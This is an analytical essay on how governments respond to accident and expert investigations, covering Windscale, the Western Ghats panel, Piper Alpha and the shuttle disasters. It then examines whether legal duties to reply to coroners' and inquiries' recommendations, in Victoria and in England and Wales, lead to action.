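PwC never finished its report on Robodebt, so nobody knows what the government would have done with a final version. Investigators did finish their reports in four other cases, which concerned a fire at a British nuclear site in 1957, the ecology of an Indian mountain range, an explosion on a North Sea oil platform in 1988, and the loss of two American space shuttles. Governments withheld the reports on the fire and the mountain range and readily accepted the others. But the British government acted on the fire while keeping the report secret, and NASA made reforms publicly and then let them lapse.

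### Windscale

On 10 October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Staff had been carrying out a routine procedure to release energy built up inside the reactor. The fire spread radioactive iodine, and the government banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres, according to IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*.

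The Authority, the public body that ran the reactor, also ordered the investigation. Its chairman appointed a committee under Sir William Penney, who led Britain's nuclear weapons group. According to a summary published with the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, the committee spent nine days at Windscale, interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October. When MPs questioned Penney's independence, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said he could think of nobody else who had the knowledge and wasn't directly involved in that part of the work (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1957).

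Macmillan took the report seriously. According to *No stranger to fall-out* (Barnaby, 1998), Lorna Arnold, the industry's official historian, later found his copy with red notes on every page. Government files opened in 1988 show that he ordered a rewrite after members of the Authority worried about the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that officials also tried to recover every copy of the original.

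On 8 November the government published a White Paper containing what Macmillan called "a less technical version" of the report, which he said Penney's own committee had prepared (Hansard (1957)). He refused to publish the original, saying it was a technical document about a defence installation.

The main reason seems to have been diplomatic. Macmillan was close to renewing Britain's wartime nuclear partnership with the United States, and the two countries signed their agreement in 1958. The Authority's secretary said in 1988 that the guidance had come from "a high political level" and mostly concerned how full disclosure would look to the Americans. The same files show that an American atomic energy team did receive information from the original inquiry. But according to Arnold's account, Macmillan feared that disclosure would help Americans who opposed cooperation, and they were probably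 not the people who received the briefing.

It is less clear how much the White Paper hid. It included the Authority's own view that the causes were inadequate instruments and "faults of judgment by the operating staff", which the Authority traced to "weaknesses of organisation". In 1957 Viscount Stonehaven praised the White Paper's frankness and said it contained no whitewashing (Hansard (1957)). In 1988 a minister said the newly opened files held nothing about the causes or effects of the fire that wasn't already public (Hansard (1988)).

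Arnold objected to the way the White Paper treated the staff. She concluded that the plant had so many deficiencies that the fire was "an accident waiting to happen", and that the government had publicly blamed people who had acted with great courage. She also said that a well-known man, whom she wouldn't name, had pressed her to leave this out of her book. If Arnold and the minister are both right, the White Paper was fair about the physical causes but unfair about who was responsible.

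The government responded to the fire while keeping the report secret. Macmillan asked Sir Alexander Fleck, a businessman with a scientific background, to chair three committees on the technical lessons and on the Authority's organisation. By July 1958 the Authority was strengthening its safety branch as Fleck had advised (Hansard (1958)). The government published Fleck's final report that month, though Macmillan had at first promised only to consider publishing the committees' reports.

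Windscale had two plutonium reactors, and the fire had damaged only one. Fleck's final report recommended restarting the other after the Authority had fitted better instruments and made other changes (Hansard (1958)). By November the Authority had instead decided to seal both, and Macmillan gave MPs no reason (Hansard (1958)).

So the closure went further than the experts had publicly advised, but the Authority may not have lost much by it. Stonehaven had told the Lords that the reactors were likely to last ten years and had already existed for seven. The changes Fleck wanted might have given the Authority only two or three more years of plutonium.

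The fire also hastened the creation of a nuclear inspectorate that people had already proposed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*. The Ministry of Power created the inspectorate in 1960, a year after Parliament passed a licensing law (The National Archives' *Records of the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations and successors*).

The new inspectors had no power over Windscale. Reginald Maudling, the minister who introduced the bill, told MPs that it would be "rather pointless" to make the Authority apply for licences, because its own people knew the most about reactors (Hansard (1959)). The prime minister would instead direct the Authority to follow the inspectors' code as far as practicable.

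Maudling's argument was reasonable in 1959, when the Authority had most of the country's nuclear experts. But the inspectorate soon built up its own expertise. In the early 1970s it stopped construction of two reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design, and the redesign took nearly 18 months, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The Authority's fuel-processing work came under the licensing law in 1970, when a new company took it over, but the Authority itself stayed exempt until the 1990s.

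Secrecy probably did little to delay the technical changes, because the people who had to make them had read the report or helped to write it, and had good reason to want better instruments. Outside inspection, however, would have taken away some of the Authority's independence. An open report might have strengthened the case for inspection, but the government had already used the White Paper to tell MPs about the weak organisation, and the Authority still got its exemption.

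### The Western Ghats

The Western Ghats are a mountain range that runs down the west coast of India through six states. In 2010 the Ministry of Environment and Forests set up the Western Ghats Ecology Expert Panel, led by the ecologist Madhav Gadgil, to study them. The panel proposed treating the entire range as ecologically sensitive and dividing it into three zones, according to an Indian website's summary of its report. It wanted to ban mining and other commercial activities in sensitive areas.

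This report fits less well with the other three because it followed no accident and threatened governments mainly through its recommendations, which would have limited what they could allow in the mountains.

The 14 members handed in their report on 31 August 2011, and the ministry shelved it, according to Ghosh in *Environment ministry has mud on its face*. That autumn G. Krishnan, an activist, requested the summary and the panel's report on a planned hydroelectric scheme at Athirappilly in Kerala under India's Right to Information Act. An official replied that the report was "not final", because the ministry was still considering it with the six states, and told him to apply again later. Krishnan's appeal reached the Central Information Commission, which rules on disputes under the Act. The ministry also refused Gadgil's requests for appointments, according to the historian Ramachandra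 Guha.

The ministry argued that publication would harm the state's scientific or economic interests. An official also said the ministry feared "an influx of proposals" for new protected zones from individuals and organisations, so officials apparently expected people to find the report useful.

On 9 April 2012 the commissioner, Shailesh Gandhi, ordered the ministry to hand over the documents. The ministry challenged his order in the Delhi High Court and won a temporary stay (Shrivastava, 2012, *Environment ministry's desperate attempts to suppress expert panel report on Western Ghats*). On 17 May Justice Vipin Sanghi rejected the ministry's case, *Union of India versus G Krishnan*.

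According to Moneylife, Sanghi held that the report was final even though the government's policy on it was not. Without this distinction, a department could keep any report secret by leaving its policy undecided. Sanghi thought public debate would help the ministry and the states reach a decision. He also upheld an instruction to put all reports by commissions and special panels on the ministry's website within 30 days, according to Rediff's *India is engaged in unlimited exploitation of its limited natural resources* (2012).

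Krishnan won eight and a half months after the ministry received the report, whereas the British public waited 30 years for Penney's. Indian law gave members of the public a right to request the report, and a court could enforce that right.

The ruling did not oblige the ministry to follow the panel's recommendations. On 17 August 2012, three months after losing in court, the ministry appointed a working group under K. Kasturirangan, a space scientist who sat on the government's Planning Commission, to re-examine the report. The Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Report on Western Ghat* (2013) says the group was to take a "holistic and multidisciplinary" view and consider the comments the ministry had received. According to The Tribune, the group weakened the regulations that Gadgil's panel had proposed.

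Governments sometimes order a second review to help them act on the first. Macmillan also ordered further reviews, but he asked Fleck to work out how to apply the lessons of the fire, whereas Kasturirangan's group could reopen the first panel's conclusions. The ministry had a reasonable argument for this, because the restrictions would have affected people who lived and worked in the mountains, and the state governments were entitled to a say. Gadgil's panel had consulted members of village assemblies, state legislators and members of Parliament, but that wasn't the same as getting the states' agreement.

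People disagree about whether the ministry's treatment of the report led to deaths. Gadgil called the devastating floods that hit Kerala in August 2018 a man-made disaster. Firstpost's *Centre had refused to provide information on Madhav Gadgil report under RTI* reports him saying that illegal building on river beds and unauthorised quarrying had contributed. This is plausible, because buildings on a river bed leave less room for floodwater. Quarrying can also weaken a slope, so the argument extends to landslides.

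However, the monsoon rain was exceptionally heavy and would have caused serious flooding whatever the ministry had done with the report. Gadgil also blamed activities that were already illegal. If officials weren't enforcing the existing rules, they might not have enforced his panel's rules either, and new restrictions on mining would not have removed buildings already on the river beds.

Human activity may well have made the floods worse, but it doesn't follow that adopting the 2011 report would have prevented deaths. To test that, researchers would need to compare deaths in places with similar rain and slopes but different amounts of quarrying and building, then estimate how much of the difference the panel's rules would have removed. Gadgil's statement isn't that kind of evidence, and he had an obvious interest in vindicating his own report.

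### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform run by the American company Occidental Petroleum. It exploded in July 1988, killing 167 men. The British government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry.

The Department of Energy had both promoted the offshore oil industry and inspected its safety, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission had done with nuclear power. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen sharply criticised the department's safety inspectorate as well as Occidental. He recommended a single safety regulator with its own specialist inspectors, in a new division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land.

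Cullen's report came out on 12 November 1990, and the government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations (Barrell 1992). The energy secretary, John Wakeham, announced this although it meant his department would lose responsibility for offshore safety (Hansard 1991).

Several things made the transfer easy. The government could do it administratively, without a new law, and in March 1991 the energy secretary hoped to complete it by the end of April (Hansard (1991)). Tony Barrell had already moved from the HSE to the department to run the new division. The oil companies also wanted a prompt transfer, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990).

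The government also didn't have to agree with the criticism to accept the recommendation, which probably made it easier to accept. In a debate that March, a minister at the department spoke about the coming transfer of the inspectorate's work to another body and, in the same speech, strongly rejected some MPs' allegations against the inspectorate (Hansard (1991)).

The other reforms took much longer. The most important was the safety case, a document in which an operator identifies the major hazards on an installation and shows how it will control them. In 1992 the government made regulations requiring safety cases. Operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995, according to *U.K. offshore safety regime raises new challenges*, an article from the HSE's offshore division. By March 1996 the government had made four sets of new safety regulations (Hansard, 1996).

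The government accepted the recommendations in less than a day, but took about half a year to move the inspectors and five years to get the main reform working.

The government also tried to find out whether the reform was working. The Health and Safety Executive (1995) published an interim evaluation of the safety case regulations based on five studies, three of them by outside research organisations. The evaluation did much more than count completed recommendations, although the HSE was evaluating its own system.

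Of the four cases, Piper Alpha best supports the view that governments can act on criticism of themselves. But the government shared the blame with Occidental, and after the report came out the Labour Party and trade unions demanded the company's prosecution. Much of the work also fell to industry. According to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*, the companies and the HSE's offshore division shared responsibility for carrying out the report's recommendations. The Department of Energy lost some of its work, but the government only moved that work to another public body.

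### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. President Ronald Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. The commission found serious failings at NASA, the government agency that ran the shuttle. Its recommendations included a safety office with authority across the whole agency and independence from the programmes it checked.

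NASA flew 87 more missions before it lost a second shuttle. In February 2003 Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit it 81.9 seconds after launch and damaged the panels that protected it from heat.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the board began by asking why NASA had kept flying when it knew about the foam, and why managers had decided that the strike was harmless despite their engineers' concerns. The Rogers Commission had started with very similar questions about the rubber seals in Challenger's booster rockets. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on both bodies, said there were "echoes" of Challenger in Columbia.

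The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers who relied more on cumbersome regulations than on the basics of safety. It had expected a vigorous safety organisation that looked little like the one the Rogers Commission had described. The safety culture, the board wrote, was struggling to hold together "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program".

The board's words "once robust" suggest that NASA improved after 1986 and then slipped back. The board also said that managers had "undone over time" the lessons of Challenger, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. But board member Steven Wallace told reporters that "it didn't get fixed last time". Both accounts could be true of different reforms. Any real changes that NASA went on to lose needed protection from later managers and budgets, and someone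 should have checked in 1987 for any that existed only on paper.

Hindsight may make the decline look clearer than it was. The board was investigating an organisation that had just lost seven people, so it was bound to look for weaknesses. If the foam had missed, the flight would have been the 88th success in a row, and few people would have asked about the same managers' safety culture. But hindsight doesn't account for the foam problem, which NASA had known about for years.

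Besides blaming NASA, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board doubted, in another chapter, that Congress and successive administrations had paid enough to run the shuttle safely. The politicians who received the report were therefore partly responsible for the problem. An independent safety office costs money every year and is easy to see as a luxury after a long run without accidents.

The board made 29 recommendations and said NASA must carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board had "no confidence" that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. One recommendation was to create an independent engineering authority. The Rogers Commission had wanted similar independence for safety staff 17 years earlier.

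Requiring NASA to meet recommendations before flying again was a better safeguard than a general promise, because NASA wanted to fly. But the requirement covered only about half of the recommendations, and NASA no longer had that incentive once the shuttle was back in service. NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, said on the day of publication that the agency would comply fully, according to PBS NewsHour's *Crash Probe Faults Foam, Says Safety Plan a Must* (2003).

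### What separates the cases

| Report | Who ordered it | Who had most to fear from it | What the sponsor did with it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penney, 1957 | The Atomic Energy Authority | The Authority and its staff | Published a milder version within two weeks and kept the original secret for 30 years | Both reactors closed within 13 months; an inspectorate followed in 1960, without power over the Authority |
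| Rogers, 1986 | The US president | NASA | Made the report public | NASA strengthened its safety organisation, which had badly weakened by 2003 |
| Cullen, 1990 | The British government | Occidental and the Department of Energy | Accepted all 106 recommendations at once | A new regulator in about six months and a new safety system in five years |
| Gadgil, 2011 | India's environment ministry | Governments and businesses with plans for the mountains | Withheld it for eight and a half months, then ordered a second review | The second panel proposed weaker rules |

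Visible deaths seem to make it hard for a government to reject a report. After Piper Alpha and the shuttle accidents, everyone knew how many people had died and who they were. Macmillan could tell Parliament there was no evidence that the Windscale fire had significantly harmed anyone. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1988 that people believed the fire had caused dozens of fatal cancers, but nobody can attribute a particular patient's cancer to it. Gadgil's panel warned about damage that mostly hadn't happened yet. Deaths don't guarantee lasting change, though, as NASA showed after Challenger.

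Publishing a report has a weaker connection with whether the government acts on it. The British government improved safety at Windscale without publishing Penney's report, while the Indian ministry published Gadgil's and then sought a milder one. Publication gives people outside government findings they can use, but they still need a way to make the government act. It may matter more for the people who get blamed, since an open report might have spared the Windscale staff 30 years of blame.

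The cost of a reform and who pays for it fit these cases better as an explanation. The oil companies did much of the work after Piper Alpha, and the Windscale reactors were already near the end of their expected lives. The Gadgil panel wanted restrictions across an entire mountain range, with no obvious end date. NASA had to pay its safety staff from the same budget that kept the shuttle flying, so it had to choose between the two every year.

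The clearest difference between Piper Alpha and the shuttle is that after Piper Alpha, the HSE was ready to take over. It already had inspectors, legal powers and experience of dangerous industrial plants. It also had its own reasons to keep the new system going after public attention faded. NASA remained responsible for its own safety, as the Atomic Energy Authority did after Windscale, and no outside agency stood to lose if standards slipped.

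However, ownership could also explain the Piper Alpha result. The oil platform belonged to a private company, while the reactors and the shuttles belonged to the state, and governments may be more willing to regulate companies than themselves. In 1959 Maudling told MPs that it would be contrary to all practice for one government department to license another, and Britain's nuclear weapons factories did not come under the inspectorate until 1997. These cases are not enough to tell the two explanations apart, because Piper Alpha was both the only hazard with a rival regulator ready to take over and the only one in private hands.

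Four chosen cases also can't show how common each outcome is. All four are famous, and reports usually become famous because something dramatic happened before or after them. Historians pay little attention to governments that quietly carry out a critical report's recommendations, or that successfully suppress a report on a danger that never materialises. The US Atomic Energy Commission's unpublished update of its reactor study would have stayed obscure too if nobody had found out about it.

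Lapsed reforms are especially hard to count because, from outside, they often look the same as working ones until a second disaster happens. The Columbia disaster revealed lapses in the reforms that followed the Rogers report, and the Grenfell Tower fire did the same for the warnings that followed an earlier London fire at Lakanal House.

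## Does a duty to reply change what is done?

After the Lakanal House fire, warnings went to a British minister who had a legal duty to answer within 56 days, and he answered on the 54th. Supporters of such duties expect them to help because someone senior has to read the report, a refusal needs a reason, and campaigners can later quote a published promise back at whoever made it.

Most of the research on duties to reply concerns coroners, who investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. Coroners are permanent investigators, so the organisations they criticise did not choose them. Their reports now usually get a reply, at least in England and Wales, where replies are tracked. But no study has established that a duty to reply makes organisations do more.

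### Victoria's coroners

Several inquiries in Australia and elsewhere complained that organisations ignored coroners' recommendations. The state of Victoria responded in November 2009 with a new rule that a public body must reply in writing to a coroner's recommendation within three months, stating what it has done, if anything. The coroners' court must put the reply online.

Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety*, followed up recommendations from the first 33 months. They sent a confidential survey to the most senior person they could find in each organisation who knew first-hand what it had done, rather than rely on the official replies, which can be vague. The survey went out an average of 13 months after the recommendations arrived. They invited 153 recipients, counting an organisation once for each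 case it was involved in, and 90 (59 percent) took part. Their answers cover 164 recommendations arising from 86 deaths.

| What the organisation did | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Took the action in response to the coroner | 60 | 37% |
| Took the action, but for another reason | 59 | 36% |
| Did not take the action | 45 | 27% |

The same answers give three different rates of action. Organisations acted on 60 of 164 recommendations (37 percent) because of the coroner, and on 119 (73 percent) for any reason. If we leave out the 59 that they had dealt with for other reasons, they acted on 60 of the remaining 105 (57 percent).

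The 57 percent figure is probably the best measure of how persuasive the coroners were, because it leaves out organisations that had already acted. It is slightly generous, since in nine of the 60 cases the organisation had decided to act but was still working out how. If those nine are not counted as action, the rate is 49 percent.

Organisations had already done so much because coroners took nearly three years, on average, to get from a death to a recommendation. When organisations had acted for another reason, they most often cited their own internal investigation, which they did for 28 of the 59 recommendations. They cited the coroner's investigation for 12 and the expectation of a recommendation for six. Coroners therefore deserve some credit for action that the 37 percent figure leaves out.

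The survey also covered organisations' reasons for accepting recommendations. Preventing injury or death was an important reason for 56 of the 60, and the risk to the organisation's reputation was important for 37. Having to reply, and having the reply published online, mattered to 31 of the 60 (52 percent).

Those 31 recommendations are 19 percent of the 164. If respondents judged their own motives correctly, that is about the most the duty could have achieved directly, and the duty was usually one reason among several. People may not like to admit acting to avoid embarrassment, so the true share could be higher. It could also be much lower, since a reason can be important without changing the decision.

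Of the 90 recipient organisations, 67 thought the duty to reply was a good idea, and 71 estimated that their reply had cost less than $20,000 to prepare. But only 43 expected the new rules to reduce preventable deaths and injuries.

### What the Victorian figures can't show

Sutherland and colleagues say they were not evaluating the duty. They had no comparison group of organisations that received similar recommendations but didn't have to reply.

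The researchers also surveyed only organisations that had replied to the coroner, so the survey excludes any that ignored the duty. Three organisations refused in advance to take part, and between them they had received recommendations in 34 of the period's 146 cases. Nobody checked whether the rest were telling the truth. The researchers suggest treating the 27 percent rejection rate as a minimum.

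The Victorian law exempts ministers, which is the largest gap in the evidence on whether governments act on investigations that blame them. Regulators, departments and hospitals made up about two-thirds of the respondents, so there is decent evidence about public bodies but none about the politicians in charge of them.

Two older Australian studies allow a crude comparison. Watterson and colleagues published one in 2008, before Victoria's duty began. It found that organisations in the state had accepted 39 percent of recommendations at least in part, which looks close to the later 37 percent. But Watterson's team could not classify another 34 percent, so the earlier rate could have been anywhere from 39 to 73 percent.

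The other study was a 2006 review of public agencies in Queensland, which had no general duty to reply. It found that agencies had carried out 68 percent of coroners' recommendations at least in part. The review counted action taken before or after the recommendation, so the comparable figure for Victoria is 73 percent. The five-point gap is very weak evidence because the two states were measured in different years by different methods, but it does make a large effect from the duty to reply seem less likely.

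Victoria's exemption for ministers could provide a better test. Coroners there can address recommendations to anyone, so researchers could compare what ministers and public bodies did about them before and after November 2009. If public bodies improved and ministers didn't, the duty to reply would be the most obvious explanation.

Some laws elsewhere place the duty to reply nearer the top of government. In the United States, the transportation secretary has 90 days to answer a safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the country's accident investigator. The Federal Advisory Committee Act gives the president a year to tell Congress what he will do about a public report from a presidential advisory committee, or why he will do nothing. India's Commissions of Inquiry Act requires the government to present a commission's report to the legislature within six months,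 together with a memorandum of the action it has taken.

The American advisory committee rule and the Indian rule are more relevant here than the Victorian law because they apply to sponsors who ordered the investigation themselves. But a sponsor can avoid a duty to reply by choosing another kind of investigation. India's Western Ghats panel was not a commission under the 1952 Act, so the environment ministry never faced the six-month deadline.

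### Replies that don't answer

An organisation can meet a deadline for replying without committing to do anything. In *Mandatory responses to public health and safety recommendations issued by coroners*, Sutherland, Kemp and Studdert (2016) examined the official replies from the first three years of Victoria's rules. Most arrived within three months and were signed by a senior manager. Of the replies the researchers matched to 282 recommendations, only 44 percent stated whether the organisation had acted or would act.

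The vague replies were also strongly associated with doing nothing, so it is hard to defend them as cautious drafting by organisations that were doing the work. If one of these letters doesn't clearly state any action, a reader can reasonably assume there was none.

Replies in England and Wales have similar faults. Baker and colleagues (2023) read 210 replies to coroners' reports on deaths connected with mental health, according to a summary in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*. Some were generic and didn't address the coroner's concerns. In others, the respondent cited an existing policy that would not have prevented the death, or blamed another organisation.

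These weaknesses limit the replies' value as evidence. In Victoria, a count of replies would show high compliance with the duty to reply, but the public could not tell from more than half of the letters what had happened.

### The 56-day rule in England and Wales

A coroner in England and Wales who believes that someone should act to prevent further deaths must report this to whoever has the power to act. Before 2013 coroners could choose whether to write such a report (*Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*). Recipients, including government departments, must reply, describing what they have done or plan to do, or explaining why they propose nothing.

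In these reports, coroners can raise concerns but have no power to recommend particular measures. Durran (2025), in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, complains that journalists often get this wrong. Recipients therefore have a lot of freedom in how to answer, and nobody can calculate an implementation rate because there are no proposed actions to count.

Coroners issued 713 Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports in 2024 and 654 in 2025, according to the UK Government's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). An organisation that fails to reply breaks the law but faces no penalty. At the end of 2024 Alexia Durran, the Chief Coroner, began publishing the names of those that hadn't replied. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) now covers four periods.

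| When the reply was due | Reports missing at least one reply |
|---|---|
| 1 January to 13 December 2024 | 25 |
| 14 December 2024 to 13 June 2025 | 12 |
| 14 June to 12 December 2025 | 9 |
| 13 December 2025 to 14 June 2026 | 3 |

The drop from 25 to 12 overstates the decline in non-replies because the first period was almost twice as long as the others. Adjusted to six months, the first figure is about 13. Non-replies therefore hardly declined in the first half-year after the naming began, then fell to a quarter of that level over the following year. The figures are approximate because the Chief Coroner's policy is to remove from the list those who later reply.

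The first list was embarrassing for the government because ten of the 25 reports had gone to the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for policy on coroners, or to its prison and probation service. Neither has appeared in any of the three later lists.

Publicity may have prompted the ministry to reply to more reports. But with the ministry's help, Durran also sent coroners an updated list of contact details for government departments, and some replies may have been missing because the reports went to the wrong contact. The two changes happened at about the same time, so any effect of the new list could be mistaken for an effect of naming non-repliers.

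By September 2025 only 16 of the reports issued in 2024 still lacked a reply, which is about 2 percent. The law firm Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026) takes this as a sign that the system works fairly well and may not need major reform. Academic studies paint a much worse picture:

- King's College London's *Coroners' advice to prevent future maternal deaths ignored* (2025) describes a study of 29 reports about women who died during or after pregnancy between 2013 and 2023. It found that 62 percent had no answer.
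- *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* found that fewer than half of recipients had replied or had their reply published.
- *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* counted replies to reports about patients on blood-thinning drugs. NHS bodies had answered 60 of 118, and government bodies five of 17.

The studies and the official figures probably disagree because they counted different things. Outside researchers can see only the replies that the Chief Coroner has published. Under the current policy, described in the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, some replies may never be published, for example because they challenge the coroner's decision. The official list is based on checks with coroners' offices. The studies also cover earlier years, before anyone published a list of non-repliers.

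The official figure is the better guide to recent compliance, and the academic figures overstate how often organisations failed to reply. Compliance before 2024 may still have been poor. Nobody seems to have checked the older replies with coroners' offices, so researchers can't say how much of the apparent improvement is real.

### Nobody's job to check

In England and Wales, a coroner's role ends once they have sent a report. Durran thinks this is right, because coroners are "judges, not regulators". She tells them in her guidance that even chasing a missing reply would exceed their powers. They may instead tell the bereaved family and the report's other recipients that an organisation hasn't answered, in the hope of a late reply. If a reply is inadequate, they can send it to a regulator or national body that might be interested.

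Clyde & Co object that, under this approach, organisations that worry about their reputation will answer while others carry on ignoring the law. They add that involving the family after the inquest could prolong their distress, just to get a letter that the organisation already had a duty to write.

Durran says the public sometimes presses coroners to monitor what happens after their reports because no other system oversees the replies. The Chief Coroner's *Update on categorisation of Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* leaves any use of the lessons to government departments and other relevant bodies, which are often the organisations the reports are about.

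It is unclear whether the reports save lives. *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths* (Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of reports on suicide and mental health. Coroners had raised similar concerns year after year, including poor communication between services and long waits for treatment. The reviewers take this as a sign that the reports have had limited effect.

That is reasonable but not conclusive. A coroner writes a report only after someone has died, so if a hospital learned from an earlier report and prevented the next death, these studies would not show it. Researchers would need to compare death rates at organisations that received a report with rates at similar ones that didn't.

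### From Lakanal House to Grenfell Tower

The Lakanal House case shows what a duty to reply can fail to achieve even when the recipient obeys it. On 3 July 2009 a fire in the south London tower block killed six people. After the inquests, the coroner, Frances Kirkham, wrote to Eric Pickles, the minister responsible for housing and building rules in England. The rule she used only allowed a coroner to report the danger to someone who might be able to act, but her letter also made specific recommendations.

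The letter, Kirkham (2013), in *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009*, is dated 28 March 2013. Among other things, she asked the department to:

- clarify its advice on whether residents of a burning tower block should stay in their flats or leave
- encourage landlords to consider fitting sprinklers in existing tower blocks
- review Approved Document B, the official guidance on meeting the fire safety rules for buildings.

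Kirkham called Approved Document B "a most difficult document to use". She wanted it to give clear guidance on how fire spreads over the outside of a building and on when building work might weaken existing fire protection. She also wanted people who maintain and refurbish buildings to be able to understand it, including those who weren't experts in the regulations.

Pickles (2013) replied on 20 May, two days before the deadline. His letter dealt with most of her points individually. He said that guidance funded by the department and published by the Local Government Association in 2011 already covered the advice to residents and the inspection of flats. Officials had recently written to social landlords about sprinklers, after another coroner reported on the deaths of two firefighters in Southampton. He rejected a proposal to make landlords keep information boxes for fire crews in tall buildings,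 calling a legal requirement "unnecessary and disproportionate".

He was more encouraging about Approved Document B, though he thought fire protection was complex and should remain partly a matter for professionals. The department had commissioned research for a formal review, and he expected a new edition in 2016/17.

This was a good letter by the standards of the Victorian replies. It arrived on time, a Cabinet minister had signed it, and it contained an explicit refusal and a promise with a date. Kirkham had no power to do anything further, even if the department broke the promise.

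The department had not published the new edition when Grenfell Tower, in west London, caught fire in June 2017. The fire spread up combustible cladding on the outside walls and killed 72 people.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, devotes a chapter to the government's response to Lakanal House. It concluded that the drive to cut regulation so dominated the department's thinking that it ignored, delayed or disregarded even matters that affected people's lives. A House of Lords committee reported the same month that it had heard the Grenfell fire might never have happened if the government had made the changes the Lakanal inquest recommended (UK Parliament, *How do we make public inquiries more efficient and effective*, 2024).

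It is less certain that keeping the promise would have prevented the fire. Contractors finished refurbishing Grenfell Tower in 2016, so a new edition published on schedule in 2016/17 would have come too late to influence the choice of cladding. To influence that choice, the department would have had to clarify the section on outside walls within about a year of Kirkham's letter, without waiting for the full review. The inquiry also found that companies selling the cladding and insulation had misled the market, and clearer guidance might not have stopped them.

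It seems the government could have clarified the guidance quickly. Apps argued in Inside Housing in 2018 that the "clarified" guidance it published after Grenfell showed how large an opportunity it had missed after Lakanal House. The main fault in the 2013 reply may therefore have been the date it proposed, and no response duty requires a recipient to propose an early date.

In 2013, Pickles rejected a coroner's recommendation for information boxes. Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as 'disproportionate' in 2013* reports that the Grenfell inquiry later made the same recommendation. Pickles may have had a reasonable case when he argued that fire crews could already get the information in other ways, including from terminals in fire engines. But he had to make that case only once, in a letter to a coroner who could not question it.

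The inquiry also asked the government to review Approved Document B again and publish a revised version as soon as possible, and the government accepted this in full. According to the UK Government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026), officials had consulted on changes and expected to publish recommended updates in 2027, 14 years after Kirkham's letter. The government has made other changes to the guidance since the fire.

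### Should ministers have to answer public inquiries?

A British minister had a legal duty to reply to Kirkham, who was investigating six deaths. The Inquiries Act 2005 places no such duty on a minister who receives a public inquiry's report, however many people died. The difference is hard to justify in principle, especially as the minister usually chose to hold the inquiry and the government paid for it.

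The Lords committee that reviewed the system in 2024 called it "inexcusable" to leave inquiry recommendations undone, particularly those the government had accepted. It mainly proposed a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament. The new committee would publish inquiry reports and government replies in one place, question ministers and officials about their progress, and keep a public record of each recommendation, perhaps rated red, amber or green.

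The joint committee would also monitor recommendations from major inquests. If it had existed in 2013, it could have asked the housing department every year what had happened to the Approved Document B review. But it would monitor only recommendations that the government had accepted, so it would not have followed up the one on information boxes.

The Lords committee also repeated an older demand for a reply within three months, with a plan for carrying out the accepted recommendations and yearly progress reports to Parliament. The UK Government partially accepted this in February 2025. It argued that designing a policy, costing it and getting other departments to agree can take longer than three months, and noted that an earlier government had thought six months more realistic. It offered to cover the subject in published guidance but did not commit to new legislation.

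Whether the government has three months or six to reply seems fairly minor. Inquiries that finished in the previous five years took almost five years on average, so an extra three months adds little to the total wait. The implementation plan and the yearly reports would do more to prevent another Lakanal House, because they would require the government to return to the subject after its first reply.

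The government said only that the proposed joint committee was a matter for Parliament. UK Parliament's *Government response to House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) reports that Lord Norton still said the government had agreed with all the principal recommendations of the Lords committee he had chaired, which was a generous reading of its response. The government's voluntary online record does include a searchable dashboard of the Grenfell recommendations.

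Victoria's experience suggests that governments can treat a duty to reply as a reason not to do more. In 2016 the state government answered a request for a body to monitor whether public agencies carried out coroners' recommendations. Its reply, reproduced in The Greens' *Coronial recommendations* (2016), called the existing system effective and emphasised that the court had to publish every response. The study from the same year found that most of those responses did not say whether anyone had acted.

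### The case against compulsion

The democratic objection to binding recommendations is that investigators, unlike ministers, don't answer to voters. A practical objection is that an investigator who has spent years on one disaster may overlook other needs that compete for the same money.

The Victorian survey gives this objection some support. Only 52 of the 90 recipients thought the recommendations they received were appropriate, and 45 expected them to prevent deaths and injuries. When organisations rejected a recommendation, the most common reasons were that it was impractical (18 of 45) or irrelevant to their work (16 of 45). Cost was a factor in 11 cases. Sutherland and colleagues note that coroners tend to consider what would benefit society and aren't well placed to judge what a measure would cost the organisation.

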